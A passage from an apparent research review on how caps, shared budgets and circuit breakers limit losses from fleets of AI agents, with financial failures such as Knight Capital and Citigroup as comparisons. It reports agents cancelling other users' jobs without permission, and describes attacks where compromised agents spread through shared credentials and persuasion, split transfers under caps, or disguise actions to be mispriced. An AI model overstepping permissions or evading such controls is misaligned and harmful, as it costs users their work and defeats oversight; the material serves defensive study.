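Forced selling makes overlap more harmful, because one bank's sales lower the value of the other's portfolio. *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (Forer, Budnick and colleagues, 2025) models many banks and assets under a common leverage limit. When each bank holds few assets, more diversification steadies prices, because each asset has more money invested in it and a given sale moves its price less. When banks already hold many assets, further diversification mainly increases the overlap and helps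 shocks spread. The paper's formula for the leverage limit also allows diversified banks to borrow more, because each one looks safer on its own. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010) finds a similar trade-off for capital requirements, which reduce the risks each institution takes but tie the institutions more closely together.

### Contagion between AI agents

Among AI agents, trouble can spread through shared passwords, tools and messages as well as through prices. Nagaraj and Lee model a large fleet in which each agent is connected at random to an average of *c* others, and a compromised agent infects each of them with probability *q*. The branching ratio *β* = *cq* is the average number of agents that one compromised agent infects directly. If *β* is below 1, outbreaks stay small. If it is above 1, an outbreak may reach a large fraction *S* of the fleet, where

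$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}.$$

Wang's tree of agents that pass on authority has the same threshold. A cap on each agent's loss does not change *β*. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents and each compromised agent loses $1,000, the most its cap allows. With a *β* of 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one compromised agent reaches an average of five agents, including the first, for an average loss of $5,000. With a *β* of 1.2, there is a 31% chance that the outbreak reaches about 3,100 agents and costs about $3.1 million.

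A company can lower *β* by giving agents fewer shared passwords, or by using different models so that an attack on one often fails on another. It can also divide the fleet into isolated groups. With a *β* of 2, an outbreak that starts from a single agent can reach 80% of an undivided fleet but only 5% of one split into 16 groups. An attacker who compromises an agent in every group can still reach 80%.

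Agents with separate passwords and tools may still be able to message each other. A compromised agent can then ask another to do something harmful and give a plausible reason, and the second agent does it with its own legitimate permissions. If each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through shared tools and persuades 0.4 more, neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give a *β* of 1.2. Nagaraj and Lee assume here that a persuaded agent goes on to spread harm by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, a large outbreak requires one of the two numbers to exceed 1 by itself. These values are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own, for instance by planting a harmless test message and counting the agents that act on it.

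### Deference

Agents may also copy one another without any attack. In a second model, Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent causes some harm of its own and adds a fraction *r* of the average harm caused by its peers. If *h* is the average harm that agents would cause on their own, the fleet's average *A* satisfies *A* = *h* + *rA*, so

$$A = \frac{h}{1-r}.$$

Deference doubles the harm when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. A shared model creates a lower bound on expected shortfall, and deference multiplies that bound too. Without a common shock, though, constant deference raises a large fleet's average harm without making it less predictable.

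The results change if agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which every agent runs on a different model, has independent bad luck, and causes an average harm of 0.15 on its own. Normally *r* is 0.1, but in 3% of cases conditions are bad and it rises to 0.6. The fleet's average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38 in bad conditions. The average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. Using different models doesn't reduce it either, because the agents are connected by their behaviour. Splitting them into groups that face independent conditions does, but slowly, and a market-wide crisis affects every group at once.

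Both results depend heavily on the assumption that peers' harm adds to an agent's own. Deference could just as well mean that an agent gives less weight to its own judgement and more to the group's. If each agent's harm is a weighted average, with weight *r* on its peers and 1 − *r* on itself, then *A* = *rA* + (1 − *r*)*h*, which gives *A* = *h* for any *r* below 1. The multiplier and the extra risk under stress both disappear. The model also does not cap the harm each agent can do. With a hard cap, the average could never exceed it, however much the agents copied each other.

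Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents become more deferential under stress, but they call this a conjecture, and it is unknown whether real agents do. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed the crowd less than human finance professionals had, although instructions to maximise profit made the models more likely to follow it when doing so was profitable.

### From markets to agents

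The market models apply directly to agents that trade. If many agents hold the same asset, each agent's sales lower the value of the others' holdings, whether a person or a program places the orders. The models also apply to agents that buy scarce goods from the same suppliers, since each purchase may raise the price for the rest. They don't apply to refund agents, because one agent's refund doesn't make another's more expensive.

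A limit can lead to forced selling only if an agent can break it without doing anything. When falling prices push a fund over its leverage limit, the fund has to raise money or sell assets to get back under it. Exchanges automatically closed borrowers' positions for this reason in the crypto liquidations of October 2025. By contrast, an agent can always obey a payment cap by not paying. The cap may send customers to other agents and use up those agents' budgets sooner, but the total paid still can't exceed the sum of the budgets. Losses in a market have no such bound, and a fund that never trades can lose money because others sell.

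Other limits on agents need checking case by case. Suppose ten agents each manage a server and must move work elsewhere whenever its load goes above 80%. All ten servers are running at 75% when one fails, and its work passes to the other nine, raising their load to 83%. Every agent then tries to hand work to the others, and each transfer pushes another server further over its limit. As with the banks that weren't allowed to buy, no arrangement satisfies all the limits, and the agents could keep moving work around until someone adds a server or raises the limit.

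## Simulations and experiments with learned agents

A company with a fleet of agents can cap each action, cap the total, or stop the fleet once losses mount. Mohammadi compared these controls in a simulated purchasing department with fifty agents, each buying for one product line. Each agent may order up to $50,000 of goods at a time, and a rate limit restricts how often. The company tolerates total losses of up to $250,000 per trading day. Each agent has some chance of proposing an order at each of the day's 1,000 time steps, and none of them is a language model.

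### Fifty agents and one price alert

The agents place about 25 orders on a quiet day, with a median value of about $15,000. The loss from an order is the part of its value that the company couldn't recover, which averages 25%. In each run, a supplier's price alert makes buying look sensible to every agent, which raises each agent's chance of ordering a hundredfold for 50 steps and adds about 125 orders.

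Every order stayed within the caps, but the total loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. The loss averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. The caps were unlikely to prevent this because the $50,000 limit was more than three times the median order, and the fifty agents could have placed $2.5 million of orders if each had placed one at the limit.

The overrun grew with the fleet. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 agents lost 48 times, or about $12 million. However, Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 throughout, and each of these totals comes to about $12,000 per agent, so the loss grew in proportion to the number of agents. If the tolerance had also grown with the fleet, at $5,000 per agent, the loss would have stayed at about 2.4 times the tolerance. Even without a price alert, the 500 or so orders that 1,000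 agents place on a quiet day would lose roughly eight times the $250,000 tolerance.

A fixed tolerance is still a reasonable assumption, since a company can't bear larger losses just because it has started more agents. But the 48-fold overrun isn't evidence that large fleets behave worse than small ones.

The alert causes the overrun by multiplying the number of orders by six, not by making the agents buy at the same moment. The tolerance covers the whole day, so the same 150 orders spread evenly over it would lose just as much. A company that had set its caps by watching quiet days would have seen losses of about $100,000 and concluded that they were well below the tolerance.

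### Charging for an action before it happens

The main alternative in the simulation is a shared account, the irreversibility budget. A program outside the agents' control checks every proposed action. It classifies the action by the tool and the request, not by the agent's own description, and treats any action it can't identify as the kind with the highest charge that fits. It then charges the budget a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after recovery. In the simulation, the charge is 52% of an order's value because the unrecoverable part stays below that in 95% of cases.

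Next, the program checks the balances of the agent, the workflow the agent belongs to and the company. If the charge would take any of them over its limit, the program refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three accounts in one indivisible step, so that no other agent can claim it, and confirms the charge when the order goes through. If the agent cancels the order, the program releases the reserved amount. In a test on a single machine, reserving and confirming took a median of 2.6 microseconds, although a real system would also have to save each reservation and coordinate between machines.

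A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, so a budget of $250,000 covers 32 such orders. These orders lose $3,750 each on average, or $120,000 in total, which is 48% of the tolerance. In the simulation, the loss stayed near that level at every fleet size. No run with fifty agents exceeded the tolerance, but with only 300 runs, the true chance of exceeding it could be as high as 1.3%.

About half of the tolerance goes unused because the budget counts every order at its bad-case loss, and the bad cases rarely all happen together. The company could double the budget to use the other half, but the loss would then exceed the tolerance in 33% of runs.

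Charging each order by its likely loss lets agents complete more business than counting it at its full price. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, the agents completed 1.8 times as much business under the budget as under a face-value cap. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the kinds of purchase became more alike.

### Split transfers, late stops and refused orders

Mohammadi also simulated an attack and a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance.

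| Control | Loss as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Caps on each order | 2.4 |
| Caps on each order, during the attack | 3.9 |
| Circuit breaker that knows losses at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

In the attack, compromised agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the caps, and all of it went through. With the shared budget, only $459,000 went through however finely they split it, because the pieces together used as much of the budget as a single transfer would. These transfers counted against the budget at the usual 52% of their value and used about $239,000 of the $250,000 available, leaving almost nothing for honest orders. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the amount the attackers moved to $200,000.

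An attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. In a test over three budget periods, an attacker who did this got 72% of the campaign's value through. A company therefore also needs a limit over a longer period, but it has to choose the size carefully. The single long-period limit that Mohammadi tried either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

The circuit breaker worked well when it received loss data immediately. It let the company use its whole tolerance and overshot by only 3%, so a company with perfect information might prefer it to the budget. But a company rarely knows on the day of an order how much of the money it will recover. When the loss data arrived 50 steps late, a delay as long as the surge in orders, the breaker was barely better than having none.

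The budget's main drawback is that it refuses work. It let through all the ordinary orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the orders during the surge, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for the next budget period. Letting a separate authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of that later work but added $75,000 of exposure, which the system records as approved. Giving each workflow its own budget also helped when one workflow misbehaved, raising the share of the neighbouring workflow's work that got done from 48% to 89%.

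The simulation does not count the cost of refusing orders, so its results show how well each control limits losses but not which one leaves the company best off. If the supplier really is about to raise its prices, refusing 86% of the orders could cost the company more than the losses it avoids.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the sum of the charges, so it limits the actual loss only if the charges are high enough. In the main simulation, Mohammadi took the charges from the same distribution that generated the losses, which no real company could do.

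When charges were half their correct level, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget gave nearly the same result, as expected, because halving every charge lets through twice as many orders. When charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed business went through. A company should err on the side of charging too much, because it would soon notice that its agents had stopped buying but might not discover undercharging until the losses arrived.

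Attackers can also try to get an action priced wrongly. When they disguised final transfers as refundable ones, they moved $1.0 million and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The program therefore has to identify each action itself, and the company has to trust the people who write the program's definitions of actions.

The hardest failure to prevent can happen without an attacker. The event that makes every agent buy might also make it harder to back out, reducing average recovery from 75% to 25%. The average order would then lose 75% of its value, while the budget is still calculated from a 52% loss. In this case, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the account showed no overrun. Nagaraj and Lee's simulated attacks similarly made harm more frequent and recovery worse at the same time.

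Raising the charges after the surge begins helps only if it happens almost immediately. A delay of five steps still led to overruns in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising them. During the surge the fleet proposes an average of 2.5 orders per step, so it can use up a full budget in about 13 steps, and ordinary orders have often used part of the budget before the surge begins.

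Charging the full price of every order to the budget would avoid this problem, because the company can't lose more on an order than it pays. But the budget would then cover only 16 median-priced orders, and a quiet day has 25 orders.

### Fixed shares for each agent

A shared account requires every agent to go through the same gate. The company could instead give each agent a fixed share of the budget, which would limit the total without any communication between agents. Mohammadi lists this alternative but gives no result for it. Each of the fifty agents would get $5,000, but the median order uses $7,800 of budget, so the agents would have to turn down more than half of their orders even on a quiet day.

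*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports a small live test that shows the same problem. Three agents each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents, but the agents had to budget 0.031 cents because they couldn't know the exact cost in advance.

| Arrangement | Total budget | Calls made | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, with spending recorded after each call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
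| Shared budget, with 31 units reserved before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal fixed shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal fixed shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

When spending was recorded only after each call, all three agents checked the balance before any of them had reduced it, as did the ten agents that each withdrew $100 from one account. Reserving units before each call prevented the overrun but let only one agent proceed, because two reservations come to 62, which is more than the total. A second agent could have proceeded if it had waited for the first to finish and release its 8 unused units. Fixed shares of 20 were too small for any call, and dividing the total this way worked only when Khan raised it to 100.

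All 30 trials of each arrangement gave the same number of calls and the same result on whether the budget was kept. This adds little confidence because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the trials were almost copies of one another. The budget limited spending on the model rather than harm done by the agents, but the same mechanism applies to any limit. Fixed shares waste little when each share is much larger than a typical action and the agents need similar amounts, and the waste becomes large as actions grow or demand becomes uneven.

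### How alike real agents act

The simulation assumes that one alert affects every agent. To see whether real agents behave this way, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. τ-bench gives agents customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in material that agents read.

Agents had attempted 165 τ-bench tasks at least three times each. The analysis treated the attempts at each task as a fleet and tested whether they led to the same outside actions, such as payments, refunds or deletions, more often than chance would explain. The agreement exceeded chance by as much as 198 standard deviations, which leaves no doubt that it is real but gives little idea of how strong it is.

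Much of this agreement may also be harmless. If a customer is owed a refund, every competent agent will issue one. These decisions are correlated, but a company has no reason to hold money in reserve against them because they are correct.

The AgentDojo runs come closer to the simulated price alert. The analysis covered 35 planted instructions, each appearing in at least 20 runs with various user tasks. On average, agents took the same kind of outside action in 84% of the runs that shared an instruction, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. However, the categories are broad, so two agents that both send a message seem to count as acting alike even if one is obeying the attacker and the other is answering its user.

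The benchmarks can't establish Mohammadi's conclusion that shared triggers are the usual case, because their designers chose the tasks and planted the instructions. They measure how agents respond to the same situation, but not how often a company's agents would face the same situation on the same day. The runs also lost no real money, and they were separate, so no agent could use up another's budget or react to another's actions.

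In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of agents that did affect one another. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. The first could process six jobs per round and the second could process two, so a group that divided its jobs well between them could finish in two rounds.

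When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all twelve groups behaved identically. In each group, all sixteen agents chose the larger server, which rejected ten. Those ten switched to the smaller server, which accepted two. The remaining eight went back to the larger one, and after three rounds two jobs were still waiting. With the request counts hidden, most rejected agents tried the larger server again and the groups finished sooner.

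Each agent's choice was sensible on its own, and the limits on the servers held throughout. The groups lost time because agents with the same information and the same model made the same decision. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues put a number in each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups spread out more across the servers and completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they shared one. Across all groups, the agents chose each server about as often as before, so tests of single agents would not have shown the difference.

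This suggests an easy way to make some fleets less uniform, at least when any split of the work is acceptable. It wouldn't help against a malicious instruction that every agent should refuse.

### Safe on average

Even a single agent's losses can vary greatly from run to run. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25 per run. An agent that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10. This agent would meet the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the average, even though one run in ten incurs four times the budget.

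Tetteh and Fleming measured how common the problem is among simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves towards goals and incurs costs for safety violations. In the running tasks, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. A run can last 1,000 steps, so a running robot's total cost can reach 40 times its budget even though it never incurs more than 1 on a step.

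The first experiment covered nine combinations of five standard training methods and three navigation tasks, with 100 runs of each trained robot. The expected shortfall, here the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine combinations, the average over all runs also exceeded the budget, so the average alone was enough to show that those robots were unsafe.

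The results that fit the paper's title are fewer, but some are striking.

| Task and training method | Average cost | Expected shortfall, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, CPO | 19 | 139 |
| Pushing an object, SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 |
| Pushing an object, OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 |

All three averages are below 25. A company that looked only at the average would have approved the robot in the last row, even though its worst tenth of runs used about eight times the budget. None of the three robots did its task well. The first scored 2.9 on a task where other methods scored about 25, and the other two scored roughly zero.

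The researchers then tried to shrink the tail in the navigation tasks, using four kinds of stricter training across 38 training runs. One showed the robot how much of its budget was left and penalised it for going over. Another raised the penalty whenever recent runs had gone badly. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing the task, but the bad runs remained. On the main task, the expected shortfall stayed above about 130 even when the robots achieved almost nothing.

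The running tasks went much better. Tetteh and Fleming trained robots with OQ-SAC, a method that penalises each action by its predicted cost in bad cases. In three of the four running tasks, every trained robot kept its expected shortfall within the budget, and in the fourth, four out of five did. On one task, OQ-SAC scored 2,868 with an expected shortfall of zero, while a standard method scored 3,255 with an expected shortfall of 597. The standard method also reached an expected shortfall of zero when trained to an average cost of 10 instead of 25, but its score fell to 1,693, and they tried this with only one trained robot.

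Their explanation is that training can control the tail when the robot has a reliable way to be both safe and productive. In the running tasks, a robot can stay well below the speed limit, but in the navigation tasks, the hazards may lie where it has to go. On one navigation task, only 7% of runs were both safe and productive. The explanation is plausible, but at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Each estimate of the tail is also based on only ten runs per robot.

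Counting the runs that stay within budget doesn't measure how far the others exceed it. In a two-hazard variant of the goal task, 94% of runs stayed within the budget, but the worst ten out of 100 averaged a cost of 116. Since four of those ten were within the budget, the other six must have averaged at least 177, or seven times the budget.

All of these methods train a robot to stay within the budget, but none of them stops the robot when it reaches the limit, as a gate on payments would.

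### Teams that share a limit

A hard limit on the total does not determine how much useful work gets done within it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave between 4 and 16 researchers one agent each to manage computing jobs overnight. The jobs drew on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million, with a shared limit of 400,000 tokens a minute. The agents could message each other, and any agent could cancel any job.

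Each team's score was the value of its finished jobs as a percentage of the value achievable under the best possible plan. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the users scored 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, teams scored 12% and the single agent scored 32%. Teams that couldn't exchange messages scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Larger teams did worse partly because they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Many agents also did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models instead did too much, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times a night. Nights with such interference usually produced more valuable work than nights without it, though it still harmed the users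 whose jobs were cancelled.

Fixed shares wouldn't have solved the problem. In the scenario above, one of four users had 40 tests to run for an executive review, at 1.8 million tokens each. An equal share of 25 million tokens would have been enough for 13 of them. Another user would have received the same share towards a job that needed 90 million tokens and could wait until Friday.

Adding a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. In a different task, where agents placed a group order together, a check on a single action helped by blocking the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. When the researchers repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request, the teams honoured it 73% of the time with this check and 46% without it.

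Paliskara and colleagues never ran the teams without a budget, so the study can't show how much loss a total cap prevents. It does show how much such a cap can reduce useful work when nobody decides who should get the money.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members all worked for the same user. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

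No program could both meet the spending limit and treat every patient with sepsis. With spending limited to an average of $1,000, a program can treat at most 14 of the 100 patients in the test, and 28 of them have sepsis. A team that put the limit first would miss at least half of the cases, and the instructions state that a missed case is fatal. The example shows that a limit can fail badly when it measures money but the harm that matters is something else.

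The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

The teams tested the whole program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix the problem, which often lay outside the part that any one programmer had been asked to write. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat too high because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, though it had to support each label with a quotation.

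The experiment did not cap the loss from any action, so it is evidence about group behaviour and not about caps. But it is relevant to how long a fleet of agents can keep losing money. A cap leaves time for someone to notice a problem, but that time helps little if every agent relies on another to notice it.

Reviewing each part of the work separately didn't reliably help either. Srinivasan and colleagues had reviewers approve each programmer's part, and in some versions told them to consider the safety of the whole system, but the teams still did worse than a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the finished program's safety, with the power to change any part of it.

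A company can't easily predict which teams will need this. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task, but the smallest, at 3 points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

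## Failures of limits in financial trading

The experiments with agents risked hardly any real money. Trading firms have lost large sums through automated systems that ran under limits, and regulators can obtain the firms' records and publish what went wrong.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

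The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the switch that had turned on the old code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

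When the market opened, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without the counter, the code never stopped sending orders. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Knight Capital's average execution was for about 100 shares and lost about $115. No workable limit on order size would have blocked a trade that small, but Knight was making nearly 1,500 of them a second. In terms of cap × rate × time, even a very small cap would have allowed a large total loss because the rate and time were so large.

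Knight had checks on orders, but most of them ran before the program that split the orders, when there were only 212 valid requests. One control required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had, and it would have allowed any number of trades at ordinary prices. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the program with those that entered it. A limit has to be applied after the last step at which one action can turn into many.

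### The $2 million limit

The unwanted shares went into an account with a position limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, together more than 3,300 times the limit. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million within the first second.

Knight Capital's systems did not respond automatically when the account exceeded its position limit. The firm's monitoring screen showed positions after the trades had taken place, and it raised no alarms. The screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

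Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position. An automatic stop would have let the position grow somewhat past $2 million, but a smaller position would also have lost less per dollar, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

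Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required brokers to check the price and size of each order and to look for duplicates. It also required controls to block any order that would push total exposure past a preset credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the broker itself. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight had automatic shutdowns based on losses, but only for certain strategies in one trading group. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

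Knight also had chances to stop the faulty trading sooner. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running the old code too. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such guidance would probably have helped more that morning than a correct diagnosis.

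### Citigroup, 2022

Knight had a limit on the total, but it had no effect. The limits at Citigroup's London trading desk worked but applied to the wrong unit. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

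The desk had firm limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on the order for each stock, but no firm limit on the basket as a whole. Because the basket contained 349 stocks, the dollar limit allowed a total of $698 billion, more than the $444 billion entered by mistake. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly, each order would have been about $1.3 billion and all of them would have passed. The limits stopped some orders only because a few large companies make up much of the index.

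| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | 349 | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the firm limits on each stock | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Not suspended by later checks | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

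The two British regulators that fined Citigroup give different figures for how much of the basket got through. The FCA's public summary gives $189 billion. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, gives $196 billion. The FCA's full notice contains both figures. The larger one includes seven orders that the algorithm rejected because of missing data and markets closed for a holiday. On either count, Citigroup's limits blocked more than half of the basket.

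The trader could have stopped the rest, but the system's warnings were little help. Citigroup had a $100 million warning threshold for whole baskets, which traders could override. That morning the system lacked the data to calculate the total, so the warning gave no figure. It was one of 711 warnings in a box that showed 18 at a time, and the trader dismissed them without scrolling down. The only field the trader used to check the size showed −58 million, because a missing price had defaulted to −1. A final confirmation box showed about $196 billion, but the trader clicked OK.

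Citigroup avoided a far larger loss mostly because the algorithm was designed to sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day, a schedule that was in effect a rate limit. Other checks suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion during trading. The trader noticed an unexpected position after about ten minutes and cancelled the basket a few minutes later. By then the algorithm had sold 24 times the intended amount. European share prices had briefly dropped, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The staff responsible for monitoring didn't find the error. One team emailed another about it 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

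### Choosing a better limit

Citigroup afterwards cut the limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Across 349 stocks, that still allows about $87 billion, or 1,500 times the intended trade. The more important change was a firm limit of $4 billion on the whole basket, a version of which the bank's New York desk had used since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the entire order.

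Even a $4 billion limit is 69 times the intended trade, but the desk needs room for larger trades. The basket was a first step in hedging a client's trade that morning worth roughly $1.1 billion, so a $100 million limit that nobody could override would have interfered with ordinary business. A limit on each basket is also a per-action cap, so two $3 billion baskets would both pass.

A limit on each stock relative to its normal trading could also have worked. Citigroup blocked orders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily trading, but it didn't apply this limit to orders that went through the algorithm. The FCA found that applying it would have cancelled every order in the basket. A $600 million sale is routine for a few giant companies but far too large for a small one. A dollar limit has to be loose enough for the giants, while a limit relative to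 normal trading can be tight for companies of any size.

Limits also need upkeep. One of the algorithm's checks suspended a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident.

### A split order and a missing check

The PRA's notice also describes two smaller incidents at Citigroup. In May 2018 a client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number of shares in the exchange's closing auction, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million, the exchange's limit for a single order.

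Staff noticed the rejected purchase but didn't find the rejected sale until it was too late. They split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares, each below the limit, but sent only the first in time for the auction. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares, with no limit on the price, and sold none. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

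Splitting was the normal way to handle a large order, and the staff weren't trying to evade the limit. Citigroup's review concluded that its software should have split the order automatically. The exchange's limit therefore had no effect on how much the bank could buy. It also created a new risk, because it applied separately to two orders that were safe only as a pair. An AI agent that moves money between two accounts could have the same problem if a cap blocked one half of the transfer.

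In May 2021 a fault made Citigroup's system send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Four months earlier, the bank had asked its engineers to turn off some checks it considered redundant, and a software bug had also turned off the check for duplicate orders. The alarm depended on that check, so it did not sound. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped it by 14:45, after 1,066,493 orders. If the rate was steady, about 60% of those orders came after the exchange noticed.

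People can also weaken limits on purpose. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum size in one of Citigroup's pricing systems about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required. Only 31 of these changes were increases.

### Similar funds, August 2007

The Knight and Citigroup failures each involved a mistake by one firm. But in the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that pick shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses, apparently without any of them malfunctioning. Each fund would have looked hedged to anyone who examined it alone, because it bought some shares and bet against others, so a general fall in the market shouldn't have hurt it much.

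In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) used hedge-fund data and a simulated trading strategy to study that month's events. They suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell its holdings quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more cash or because the owner wanted less risk. The sale moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios. A lender's demand for cash limits what it can lose on one borrower. If such a demand caused the sale, it protected the lender by forcing the borrower to sell, and funds that owed the lender nothing bore part of the loss.

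Khandani and Lo (2011) returned to the episode with records of individual trades. From simulations, they inferred two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, temporarily pulled back. Khandani and Lo found that a simple market-making strategy would have lost money that week, which is a plausible reason for the withdrawal. A market maker that cuts its risk after a loss is being prudent, but its withdrawal makes the next forced sale move prices further.

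Khandani and Lo inferred this account of the selling from simulated portfolios, and they call their conclusions conjectures. They couldn't show which firm sold first or that a risk limit made it sell.

### Trading halts, August 2015

US exchanges limit how fast each security's price can move. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains the rules in August 2015. Trades in a large company's shares had to stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, or within 10% just after the market opened. If the best price on offer stayed at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes.

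On the morning of 24 August 2015, prices fell steeply at the open. According to an SEC staff study reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), there were 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares and themselves trade like a share. Each halt limited the price move in one product, but the products weren't failing independently. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs that most closely followed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 21 times as likely to be halted as the quarter that followed it least closely.

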